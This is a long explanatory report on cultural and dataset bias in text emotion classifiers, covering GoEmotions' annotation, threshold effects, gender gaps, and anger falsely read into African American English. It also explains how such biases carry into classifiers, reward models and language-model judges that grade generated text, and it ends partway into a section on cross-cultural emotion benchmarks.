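# Cultural and Dataset Bias in Emotion Recognition, and Its Effect on the Grading of Generated Text

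## How emotion classifiers are made, and how they come to grade generated text

Emotion recognition in text is a branch of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The tool it usually produces is an emotion classifier, a model that takes a text and returns one or more emotion labels, such as anger or joy, or a score for each. The broader term "affect" covers emotions and moods, and also how pleasant or intense they are. Sentiment analysis is coarser and sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral. Companies use these tools on customer messages, and social scientists use them to track a population's mood through its posts.

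An emotion classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. If the labellers misread a group of writers, or if the collection holds few texts by that group, the classifier will tend to misclassify the group's texts. Researchers speak of dataset bias when errors come from the make-up of the training data, and of cultural bias when errors differ between communities, such as speakers of two varieties of English or readers in two countries. Emotion classifiers and some related models now also score AI-generated text, and the same errors can affect which texts are rated as good.

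The dataset GoEmotions is a convenient example because its makers, most of them at Google, documented each step. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes 58,009 English Reddit comments, which annotators labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or with "neutral". The experiments in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) still use the dataset.

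### Whose texts and whose categories

Demszky and colleagues started with Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019, and they note that the site's users lean young and male. They kept forums with at least 10,000 comments and discarded non-English comments. Using in-house word lists, they removed the forums heaviest in offensive language and any remaining comments with offensive words. They kept milder profanity because they considered it central to learning about negative emotions.

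The next filter kept only forums with a reasonable mix of emotional tones, which the team judged by running a pilot classifier over the comments. The classifier had learned from about 2,200 examples that the researchers had reviewed themselves, so their own sense of what counts as positive or neutral helped decide which forums entered the dataset before the main annotation began. About 315,000 comments from 482 forums remained, and the team drew its sample from these at random. The share from any given country or dialect community is unknown because Reddit comments don't include that information.

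The next step was choosing the labels. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik's list adds trust and anticipation. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 154 papers, found that Ekman's list was the most common in the field and Plutchik's the second most common. The GoEmotions team wanted a finer list, partly because Ekman's has only one positive emotion, joy. In two pilot rounds covering about 5,000 comments, annotators could suggest their own labels. The team dropped boredom, doubt, indifference, calmness and "heartbroken", which annotators seldom chose or could not agree on, and added six others, including pride, relief and remorse. This process favored distinctions that the pilot annotators drew easily in English, so an emotion that another community names but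 these annotators did not had little chance of being included.

The dataset also comes with a mapping from the 27 labels back to Ekman's six, in which annoyance and disapproval both become anger. The annotators' guide defines disapproval as an unfavourable opinion, so even calm disagreement is classed as anger under the six labels.

### Whose reading and whose majority

All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment, and two more read it if the first three had no label in common. They marked only the emotions they felt reasonably confident the writer was expressing. They saw each comment by itself, without its author or the name of the forum.

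Demszky and colleagues cite, in a footnote, an earlier finding that English speakers in India and the United States judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. That finding concerned tone of voice, so it does not show whether an annotator in India knows American slang. In their closing disclaimer, they acknowledge the annotators' common origin as a potential bias in the dataset, along with Reddit's user base and the word lists. They expect all of these to affect the precision and recall of any model trained on the data.

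Before training, the team merged the votes by deleting every label that only one annotator had chosen. If two annotators read a phrase as annoyed and a third, who knows the slang, reads it as excited, this rule keeps annoyance and discards excitement. About 4,000 comments lost all their labels, so the team left them out of the training data but published them with each annotator's ratings. At least three annotators agreed on a label in only 31 percent of the comments.

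Agreement needs a measure that allows for luck. Say that two annotators look for anger in 100 comments. Each marks 20, and 12 comments appear in both sets. They agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither marked, which makes 84. But two people who each marked 20 comments at random would also agree on 68 of them on average, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the pair actually fills:

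κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In GoEmotions, it is 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger, 0.19 for annoyance and 0.10 for grief.

The same 100 comments can illustrate a classifier's errors if the classifier replaces the second annotator and the first annotator's marks count as correct. The classifier labels 8 of the 80 comments without anger as angry, a false positive rate of 10 percent. It misses 8 of the 20 angry comments, a false negative rate of 40 percent. Papers often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of comments labeled angry that are angry (12 of 20), and recall is the share of angry comments that the classifier finds (also 12 of 20). F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, here 0.6. All of these numbers depend on the reference pool, the people whose ratings count as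 correct, so a classifier that has learned its annotators' misreading of a dialect will score well if those same annotators are the reference pool.

The technology news site The Next Web (2022) reported on an audit of the GoEmotions labels by Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling. Surge AI's own workers checked 1,000 random comments and judged the label clearly wrong in 308. The original annotators had marked "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food as love. The company blamed the missing context and the annotators' unfamiliarity with American English and Reddit jokes. But it had a product to sell, and its explanation is guesswork because no American panel labelled the same comments under the same conditions. Some of its examples, such as "approval" for a comment calling two children repulsive, look more like carelessness than unfamiliarity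 with the culture.

Other evidence suggests that American readers dislike many of these labels. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues showed US evaluators the original human labels beside labels from the language model GPT-4, without revealing which was which. The evaluators consistently preferred GPT-4's labels across 990 texts on which the two differed, 438 of them from GoEmotions and the rest from two other datasets. This supports the complaint about quality, but the study also replaces one national panel with another, and readers' countries matter. In *CULEMO* (2025), labels from Germany and India for the same 400 events matched only 29 percent of the time.

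GoEmotions is unusual because its users can find out where its annotators came from. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues surveyed 154 papers, more than 50 of which created a dataset. Only a few of the works they reviewed mentioned collecting annotators' demographic details, and most of those did not use them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps across NLP. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, they used a language model to extract the reporting on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. Reporting had improved over the period, but papers still often left out annotators' social background and language proficiency. Better reporting does not by itself make annotators more diverse. The emotion benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) fully reports its annotators' ages and countries, but all of them lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, a restriction meant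 to keep their English comparable.

### Training and the threshold

To turn the merged labels into a classifier, Demszky and colleagues took BERT, a language model that had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and added an output for each label, a number between 0 and 1. During training, the software goes through the labelled comments several times and adjusts the model's weights so that the numbers rise for labels that survived the vote and fall for the others. The team trained on 80 percent of the comments and kept 10 percent for the final test.

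Average F1 on that test was 0.46. The model did best where a single word signals the emotion, as "thanks" does for gratitude (0.86). It scored zero on grief, which had few training examples. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* reports 39 grief comments and 12,823 neutral ones among the training comments with exactly one label. For anger, recall was 0.66 and precision was 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the comments the model marked as angry had no anger label. The word most strongly associated with anger in the data is a common swear word, and a model that relies on it is likely to misclassify comments from people who swear among friends.

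*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested this reliance on words using texts that describe emotional situations without naming any emotion. A seven-category classifier trained on GoEmotions data labelled only 5.2 percent of these texts correctly, compared with the 14.3 percent expected from guessing. On texts full of emotion words, it was right 82.5 percent of the time. It did detect that the keyword-free texts were more emotional than matched neutral ones, but it usually failed to identify which emotion was present. Such classifiers are therefore likely to misclassify writing that conveys feeling through events, or through idioms missing from the training data.

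The last step is setting the threshold, the cut-off above which a score becomes a label. It gets less attention than the annotators do but can change the results more. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one model with separate outputs for each of three datasets, including GoEmotions and BRIGHTER, a newer multilingual collection, and ran them all on the same 2,765 social media texts. The fear output trained on BRIGHTER flagged 70.8 percent of the texts, while the one trained on GoEmotions flagged 7.6 percent. Yet the two ranked the texts from least to most fearful in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

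Much of the difference came from how common the label was in each training set. In a made-up example, half of the training texts carry a label, and a classifier might give a new text a score of 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 2 percent of the training texts had carried the label, the starting odds would have been 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The text's odds would shrink by the same factor, to about 0.18 to 1, and its score would be 0.16. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same text would no longer receive the label.

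A user can correct this sort of mismatch by moving the threshold or shifting the scores, but these adjustments don't help when two classifiers rank the texts in different orders. Öhman and Koufakou found this problem with surprise. They compared results from training on BRIGHTER and on XED, a dataset of film subtitles. One showed more surprise in a collection of tweets from 2016 and the other in a collection from 2017, even after the researchers had put both sets of scores on a common ranking scale. The direction of a difference between two groups of writers may likewise depend on the dataset used to train the classifier.

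### What the label records

An emotion label can mean what the writer felt, what a reader thinks the writer felt, or what the reader felt. GoEmotions records what readers think the writer felt. Dataset builders do not always distinguish these meanings, and users of the resulting classifiers often treat the output as a fact about the writer.

*Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions* (Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues, 2021) is a large Polish study of readers' own feelings. About 50 people rated each of 7,000 online reviews for Plutchik's eight emotions, pleasantness and arousal. Individual ratings often lay far from the average. A model that received only the text explained 13 percent of the variance in them. Adding the reader's demographic data raised this to 14 percent, and adding a measure of how far the same reader's ratings of earlier reviews had differed from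 the average raised it to 46 percent. Within one country, a reader's demographic group was a weak guide to that reader's reactions, so an annotation team that matches a population on age and education may still misrepresent many of the people in it.

Testing whether readers' impressions match writers' feelings requires asking the writers. In *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 social media users in the United States from three age groups, two genders and three racial groups. The users uploaded 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions in them from the GoEmotions list. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three were out-group annotators, who differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

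None of the three groups matched the authors' own labels well. The majority vote reached an average F1 of 0.32 for in-group annotators, 0.28 for out-group annotators, and 0.40 for language models. The models scored higher because of their recall. On average, they found 50 percent of the emotions that authors had marked, compared with 29 percent for the in-group and 24 percent for the out-group, at about the same precision. One author, who wrote of feeling numb and having few people to talk to besides a therapist, had marked embarrassment and sadness, while the out-group's label was approval.

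The in-group advantage is statistically significant, but it is small compared with the gap between everyone else's labels and the author's own. Part of that gap must come from the posts themselves, which may leave out what a stranger would need to know. Part may come from the authors' labels, because some authors marked "neutral" on posts with clear signs of emotion, and no outsider can check what they felt. Li and colleagues also matched people on age, gender and race but not on dialect, so the advantage could be larger when posts use language that outsiders do not know.

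A much larger study compared errors on men's and women's writing. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran dictionary methods, trained classifiers and language models on 1,711,514 posts from TalkLife, a support platform that asks users to tag each post with their mood. The posts came from 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. The researchers counted a reversal error when a method read a post tagged as negative as positive, or the reverse, and a neutral error when it read a post with an emotional tag as neutral. They thought either gender's posts might be misread more often, since women are often under-represented in training data, while men on average report more difficulty putting feelings into words. Reversal errors were significantly more frequent for men in all 18 pairings of a pre-registered method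 with positive or negative sentiment, and in 115 of 144 finer pairings with single mood tags. They were not significantly more frequent for women in any pairing.

The team then looked for the same gap in human readers. In an existing dataset of 1,001 event descriptions, each written to illustrate a known emotion, annotators had guessed the emotion with the word for it removed. They were wrong in 27.8 percent of guesses about men's descriptions and 23.6 percent about women's. Human labelling could therefore be one source of the classifiers' errors, but it is probably not the only one, because the gap also appeared with dictionary methods, which score a text by its words and do not learn from labelled posts. Men may use fewer words that any of these methods can detect.

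Even a modest difference in error rates can distort a comparison. Let the same fraction *f* of men and women express some emotion, and let a classifier miss it at rate *e* for women and *e* + Δ for men. The classifier then finds *f*(1 − *e*) among the women and *f*(1 − *e* − Δ) among the men, and the women appear more emotional by

(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) − 1.

With error rates of 30 and 37 percent, this is 0.70 / 0.63 − 1, or about 11 percent. All of it is instrument bias, meaning a difference between groups that comes from the measuring model and not from the texts. Smirnov and colleagues found values above 10 percent in 48 percent of their pairings of method and mood tag, and values as high as 50 percent. On average, excitement was the most affected and annoyance the least.

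### Three kinds of grader

A grader is any model that scores text which another model has generated. Three kinds are common.

An emotion classifier can grade generated text without modification. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) runs a classifier with the 28 GoEmotions labels on each generated response and counts the response as emotionally accurate if the highest-scoring label matches a target emotion. Whatever the annotators tended to misread in Reddit comments can therefore affect the grade, but unlike a Reddit comment, a generated response has no human author who could object to the label.

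A reward model is trained on comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses to the same request. It learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. A reward model usually has no label for anger or warmth. If the people who made the comparisons preferred a certain emotional tone, that preference becomes part of a single score, where it is harder to find than in a classifier's list of labels.

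A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions to rate or compare texts in place of a human rater. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a judge reads social media posts that AI systems have passed along, names the main emotion as anger, anxiety, joy, hope or disgust, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 5. Sadness is not on the list, so the judge has to give a mournful post another label. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), the model is given the full GoEmotions list and must select every label that applies. The prompt contains no definitions of the emotions and no information about who wrote the text or for whom, so the model has to supply both from its training.

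## Anger read into African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a family of dialects with its own rules. Annotators who don't speak it may misread it, so Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had speakers of the dialect label the tweets that used it most heavily. Measured against those labels, the four best emotion models they tested wrongly reported anger more than twice as often in dialect-heavy tweets as in others.

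Researchers have found related problems in toxicity classifiers and reward models. This study used only tweets written by people and did not test chatbot replies, but the same models would probably overrate the anger in a reply that used the dialect.

### Scoring tweets for dialect

Dorn and colleagues started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped tweets with links and tweets of five words or fewer, which left 2.7 million. They used each tweet's location to match it to census data and to one of 272 neighbourhoods.

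Twitter does not record dialect, and many people use a little dialect in some tweets and none in others. The researchers therefore needed to measure how much dialect a tweet contained, known as its dialect density. Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, describe a common measure for speech, which is the number of dialect features in an utterance divided by its number of words. Dorn and colleagues adapted their feature list to tweets but calculated the score differently. Their software checks for 15 features, scores each from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. A tweet with the full score on one feature and zero on the others would get about 0.067, just below the cut-off of 0.07 for a dialect-heavy tweet.

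Most of the features are grammatical. "I be out every Friday" uses "be" for something that happens regularly, "she done left already" uses "done" for a completed action, and "She a nurse" leaves out "is". Others are slang words such as "finna". Two involve profanity, namely the n-word and "ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar". Three more depend on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The software compares the tweet's perplexity before and after rewriting the tweet in standard English.

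The density scores correlated at 0.68 with the share of African American residents in a tweet's neighbourhood. This is good evidence for the measure as an average over many tweets, but weaker evidence for its accuracy on a single tweet. Language software often parses the dialect badly, and many people who are not Black use some of its features.

### Who decided what was angry

The labelled sample had 875 tweets, 406 of them dialect-heavy. Twelve annotators, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong, with a few annotators assigned to each tweet. Three of the twelve were African American speakers of the dialect, the in-group, and the other nine did not speak it. Only the in-group ratings counted for the dialect-heavy tweets, while all ratings counted for the rest. The researchers call the resulting labels "silver" because three people cannot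 speak for a whole community.

The in-group annotators agreed more about anger than the out-group did, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.50. They also marked more anger in both kinds of tweet, and more of the other emotions, except for disgust in dialect-heavy tweets, which the out-group marked more often. Any misreading of anger by the out-group must therefore lie in which tweets they marked as angry, not in marking too many.

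### What the models got wrong

Three of the seven models, the NRC word list and small versions of the language models Llama and DeepSeek, each had an average F1 of 0.20 or less, too low for their results to be very informative. The four stronger ones were GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, a product called Latimer that builds on it, a RoBERTa classifier with the GoEmotions labels, and SpanEmo. In *SpanEmo*, Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021) trained the original English version of the model on 6,838 tweets. The model gives each of 11 emotions its own score between 0 and 1. Dorn and colleagues included it because it appeared often in recent social science papers on emotion.

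Judged against in-group annotators' labels, SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger was 25 percent on ordinary tweets and 60 percent on dialect-heavy ones. The dialect-heavy rate was 2.8 times the ordinary rate for GPT-4o-mini, 2.6 times for Latimer and 2.3 times for the RoBERTa model. These three models made far fewer such errors overall. GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate across the whole sample was 12 percent, compared with 37 percent for SpanEmo.

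Joy showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets, and Latimer 3.5 times as often. The fourfold difference starts from a low base, since GPT-4o-mini missed only 9 percent of joyful tweets overall. It also falsely reported joy less often in dialect-heavy tweets, so it applied the label less there, both correctly and incorrectly.

Average scores hide all this. SpanEmo's precision, averaged over the emotions, was 0.33 on the full sample and 0.35 on the dialect-heavy part, which looks like a small advantage for the dialect. The explanation probably lies in how common the emotions are. SpanEmo's overall rate of 37 percent is an average of 25 and 60, weighted by the number of non-angry tweets in each group:

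0.66 × 25 + 0.34 × 60 ≈ 37

So only about a third of the non-angry tweets were dialect-heavy, although dialect-heavy tweets made up almost half of the sample. Together with SpanEmo's precision (0.49) and recall (0.91) for anger, these proportions imply that the silver labels marked anger in roughly 47 percent of the dialect-heavy tweets and 12 percent of the others.

If SpanEmo's recall is the same for both kinds of tweet, then in 100 dialect-heavy tweets it would correctly flag 43 of the 47 angry ones and wrongly flag 32 of the other 53, for a precision of 57 percent (43/75). In 100 ordinary tweets, it would correctly flag 11 and wrongly flag 22, for a precision of 33 percent. Reporting only precision and recall would therefore make the model look better on the dialect, even though a tweet that was not angry would be more than twice as likely to be labeled angry if it was dialect-heavy than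 if it was ordinary.

In the study's best-known finding, which covers all 2.7 million tweets, the models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods where more African Americans lived (r = 0.27) and less where more White people lived (r = −0.51). For joy, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.27. These are medians over several models, including the weak ones but not GPT-4o-mini or Latimer, which the researchers ran on only 2,500 tweets to save money.

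Dorn and colleagues attribute the pattern to a stereotype, which may explain part of it. But nobody labelled tweets neighbourhood by neighbourhood, and in the labelled sample the in-group annotators themselves found more anger in the dialect-heavy tweets. In the example of 100 tweets of each kind, SpanEmo flags 75 and 33, a difference of 42, while the silver labels differ by 35, so its errors widen a difference already present in the labels. A correlation of 0.27 cannot separate that existing difference from the model's errors, and the error rates are much better evidence of bias.

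### How a joke becomes an angry tweet

Dorn and colleagues mention the phrase "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but which often signals banter among African Americans. Suppose that a training set has 100 tweets with the word "fool". Eighty are real insults and 20 are jokes between friends, but the annotators don't know the playful use and label all 100 as angry. A classifier trained on these labels learns to raise the anger score whenever the word appears. Someone then writes "you a fool for that one" to a friend who has just said something funny. The classifier receives only this message, without the joke that prompted it, so it returns a high score for anger and a low one for joy.

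Better annotators would fix only part of this problem. Even if they labelled the 20 jokes correctly, four out of five tweets containing the word would still be labelled angry, and a model with few other clues would still misclassify most of the jokes. The training data would also need more tweets from people who use the word playfully.

The study's two profanity features provide some evidence for this mechanism. A linear regression for each annotator and each of the four stronger models predicted the emotion labels from the dialect features in a tweet. The average coefficient for the n-word was 0.29 for out-group annotators, 0.20 for the models and 0.17 for in-group annotators. For "ass" as an intensifier, the coefficients were 0.21, 0.24 and 0.17, respectively. The strongest predictor for the in-group was completive "done", a grammatical feature. The models' anger and disgust labels were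 also more closely associated with the dialect features than the in-group's were.

These differences are modest, and averaging only the statistically significant coefficients tends to overstate weak effects. For anger, the features together explained 17 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's labels and 20 percent in the in-group's. GPT-4o-mini's labels were therefore no more sensitive to the dialect overall than the in-group's, although they may have depended on different parts of it.

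In a further comparison of each model's labels with each human annotator's, the four stronger models mostly agreed more often with the out-group than with the in-group on joy, anger and disgust, but more often with the in-group on love. One would expect this pattern if the models' training labels came largely from people outside the community.

### How solid the gap is

Three people decided every label on the dialect-heavy tweets, and for 24 percent of those tweets only one of them did. Labels from so few people are noisy. If an annotator overlooked real anger and SpanEmo found it, the model would get a false positive for being right. Such mistakes could inflate the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain it. Take 100 dialect-heavy tweets that the annotators called non-angry, of which SpanEmo flagged 60, and let *k* of the flagged ones be truly angry. To bring the rate down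 to the 25 percent of the ordinary tweets,

(60 − *k*) / (100 − *k*) = 0.25,

so *k* would have to be about 47. Speakers of the dialect would have to have missed the anger in nearly half of the tweets they called non-angry. Their high agreement with each other makes that hard to believe.

The different label rules for the two groups of tweets are a bigger concern. Only in-group annotators judged the dialect-heavy tweets. They marked more anger in general, and a tweet labeled angry can't be a false positive, so this tends to narrow the gap. But nine of the twelve people who judged the ordinary tweets were out-group annotators, with whom the models already agreed more about anger, and that would make the models look better on ordinary tweets. The net effect is unclear. Scoring both sets of tweets against the same three people would give a cleaner comparison.

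The direction is easier to guess for joy and disgust. In-group annotators marked more joy, possibly including faint joy that is easy to miss, so the fourfold difference in misses may be too large. They marked less disgust in dialect-heavy tweets than out-group annotators did, which would raise the false positive rates for disgust in those tweets.

Dialect-heavy tweets also had fewer readers, under two per tweet compared with an average of 3.4 for the other tweets, and the paper gives two accounts of how the readers' ratings were merged. In the first, a single "strong" rating was enough to label a tweet angry. The other tweets had more readers and so more chances to be labeled angry. Fewer of their supposed false positives would then be angry tweets that readers had overlooked, which would widen the gap. In the second account, the most frequent rating won, and a tie between "absent" and "strong"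 counted as present. One "strong" rating could then decide the label of a dialect-heavy tweet with two readers but would be outvoted on a tweet with three, which would narrow the gap.

For SpanEmo and the RoBERTa model, Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present from a score of 0.05, which is very low on a scale that ends at 1. This partly explains why SpanEmo found anger in a quarter of the ordinary tweets that contained none. If the scores of non-angry tweets follow a bell curve in each group, with equal spread, SpanEmo's rates of 25 percent for ordinary tweets and 60 percent for dialect-heavy ones put the two curves 0.93 standard deviations apart. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 5 percent of the ordinary tweets would then flag about 24 percent of the dialect-heavy ones. The gap would shrink from 35 points to 19, but the ratio would grow from 2.4 to almost 5. The low threshold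 therefore raises the reported percentages but, if anything, lowers the ratio. GPT-4o-mini had no such threshold, and its ratio was higher than SpanEmo's.

A harder problem is that the two groups of tweets differ in more than dialect. Profanity raises the density score, so the dialect-heavy group probably contains more swearing, and it certainly contains more anger. A model that reacts to swearing in anyone's writing would show some gap even if it handled the dialect's grammar perfectly. A misread joke affects its writer the same way whatever the cause, but the study cannot show how much of the 60 percent comes from the dialect itself.

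It is unclear which way two other limitations would bias the results. First, the tweets were more than ten years old, and slang changes quickly, so an annotator may misremember how people used a word in 2012. Second, the in-group labels record how three speakers read a tweet, which may differ from what its writer felt, as Li and colleagues found with their own in-group annotators.

### Examples in the prompt, and a model with community texts

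Dorn and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt with the language models: instructions alone, instructions with three labelled examples, and instructions with examples and explanations of them. The examples in the third kind were tweets that authors from outside the community had misunderstood, and speakers of the dialect wrote the explanations. Average F1 changed by about one percentage point at most.

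The average hides changes in individual emotions. With examples, GPT-4o-mini's precision for anger rose from 0.65 to 0.73, while its recall fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Its precision for disgust fell from 0.46 to 0.31. These figures combine both groups of tweets, so they don't show whether the gap between the groups changed.

The examples may have contributed to the problem. In the one the paper prints, the explanation identifies disgust and an undercurrent of anger in a tweet and rules out sadness, but the label is disgust and sadness. A model learning from this example gets contradictory information. The researchers also chose prompts based on their performance with Llama, one of the weak models.

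Another option is to tell the model or annotator who wrote the text. Language models labelled emotions slightly better when Li and colleagues added the author's demographic details to the prompt. In *Less Is More?*, an experiment with 500 human annotators and 250 texts, information about the author improved neither the annotators' agreement with each other nor their accuracy, except where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative. The exception is encouraging because playful insults are unclear in this way, but a system that grades generated text has no author to describe.

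The comparison with Latimer was meant to test whether more inclusive training helps. Latimer's ratio of false positives was lower than GPT-4o-mini's for anger (2.6 against 2.8) and disgust (2.3 against 2.9), and so was its ratio of missed joy (3.5 against 4.0). Its overall F1 was also a little lower (0.56 against 0.59). Dorn and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on inclusive texts makes a model fairer. For anger, however, the published rates imply a difference of about five false positives among some 215 non-angry dialect-heavy tweets, which could easily be due to chance.

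It is also unclear what the comparison tested. Dorn and colleagues describe Latimer as a GPT model fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. According to Latimer's website, it was trained on such texts, but subscribers get a "unique database" and a choice of outside models, including "Latimer + OpenAI's 4o-mini". If the product mostly looks up text in the database and passes it to an unchanged GPT-4o-mini, Latimer should behave much like GPT-4o-mini, and it did, especially once the prompt included examples. Folk tales also may not teach a model how people joke on Twitter. A model tuned on labelled posts by speakers of the dialect would be a better test.

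### Newer models and matched sentences

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and no one appears to have repeated the study on their successors with labels from speakers of the dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the closest experiment, a counterfactual test, which changes one detail of a text and checks whether the score changes. It covered 19 language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in standard English and rewrote each with features of African American English, such as habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives. The models then had to label each message as angry or not, and the prompts did not mention the dialect.

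All 19 models labeled the dialect version angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the models. Extra profanity in the dialect texts cannot be the cause, because both versions have the same content and the list of changes contains no swear words. This resolves the largest weakness of the Los Angeles study. Newer models still seem to have at least some of the problem, even when only the grammar differs.

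The experiment has no human labels, so it cannot show which version the models rated incorrectly. All 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, and both versions probably contained some anger. The experiment therefore shows that the dialect raises the anger rating of tense messages, but not how often models read anger into friendly ones. Messages converted by rule may also sound unlike anything a speaker would write, and fluent speakers might find some of them more forceful than the originals.

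Earlier tests changed names instead of dialect. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested entries to the competition whose tweets were later used to train SpanEmo. It compared sentences that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "Amanda". Of 46 systems that scored anger, 28 gave significantly higher scores to the sentences with African American names, and 30 of 45 systems that scored joy gave them lower ones. The differences were consistent but small.

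Törnberg also tested names and again found a small effect. Black names raised the share of texts that models called aggressive by an average of 1.2 percentage points, less than a tenth of the dialect's effect on anger. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts and different questions. Still, a developer who checks a grader only by swapping names could easily conclude that it treats Black writers fairly and miss how it treats the dialect many of them use.

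## Language models tested against readers in several countries

People who speak African American English and people who don't may live in the same city and share much of its culture. Readers in different countries may disagree about more than slang, because they may expect people to feel and show different emotions in the same situation. Psychologists have argued for about a century over how large these differences are, and the answer affects what counts as a mistake when a language model labels emotions for readers in Ethiopia or Mexico.

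### Universal or constructed

According to the universalist view, a few basic emotions are part of human biology, and each has an expression that people everywhere recognise. Ekman, whose six emotions many classifiers use, published the best-known evidence for this view with Wallace Friesen in 1971. They read short stories to people in New Guinea with little previous contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the face that fitted each story. The listeners mostly picked the faces that Western viewers would have picked, although they did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

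In the constructionist view, as described in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026), people learn concepts such as "anger" and use them to interpret what they sense in their bodies and surroundings. Emotions therefore have no fixed expressions, and anger can look and feel different depending on the situation, the person and the culture. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a founder of this view, has long questioned how much faces reveal, including in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence written with Adolphs and other colleagues. In Western studies, people scowl in only about 35 percent of cases of anger, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Barrett's recent work.

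That figure is evidence against a single fixed expression, but a scowl could still be good evidence of anger if people scowl much less often in other moods. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that the strict version of each view fails because the correlation between situations and expressions is neither zero nor perfect. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) tried to reconcile the two theories from an evolutionary perspective in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, but Barrett and colleagues replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025) that the theories rest on incompatible assumptions.

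In 2002, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled the results of many earlier studies. They found that people recognised emotions from other cultures more often than they would have by guessing, but did somewhat better when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This difference, which psychologists call the in-group advantage, was smaller between groups that had more contact. Most of the evidence came from faces and voices, so it applies to text only by analogy. However, Li and colleagues found a similar, small advantage with written posts in the United States.

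Cultures also differ in which feelings they value. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people would like to have, rather than the feelings they do have. According to the research summary in *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), Western cultures tend to favour excitement and other energetic pleasant states, while East Asian cultures tend to favour calm. A reader in Chicago and a reader in Hong Kong might therefore agree that a chatbot's reply sounds excited but disagree about whether it is good. A grader could label every emotion correctly and still reward emotions that its audience values less.

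Some scientists hoped that machine learning would settle the argument, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps. InternetUA reports that they concluded the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had built into them.

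*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides a concrete case of the problem, though Barrett, who co-wrote it, is a party to the dispute. Westlin and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study that had reported links between brain patterns and 34 emotion categories, making fewer assumptions about how the patterns should vary. They did not find the links and instead found large differences between individuals.

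Tests of language models can have a similar flaw. A test that allows six emotion labels and one correct answer per country gives every event a single national answer, however much people within the country disagree.

### Four hundred events in six countries

The benchmark *CULEMO* asks how people would feel in 400 situations, such as failing to tip a waiter or seeing someone wear black to a wedding. None of the questions names an emotion. The researchers wrote some of the situations, found others on the web and generated more by prompting language models. They looked for situations that would provoke different emotions in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Ethiopia and India, so emotional responses probably differ more between countries in these situations than in everyday life.

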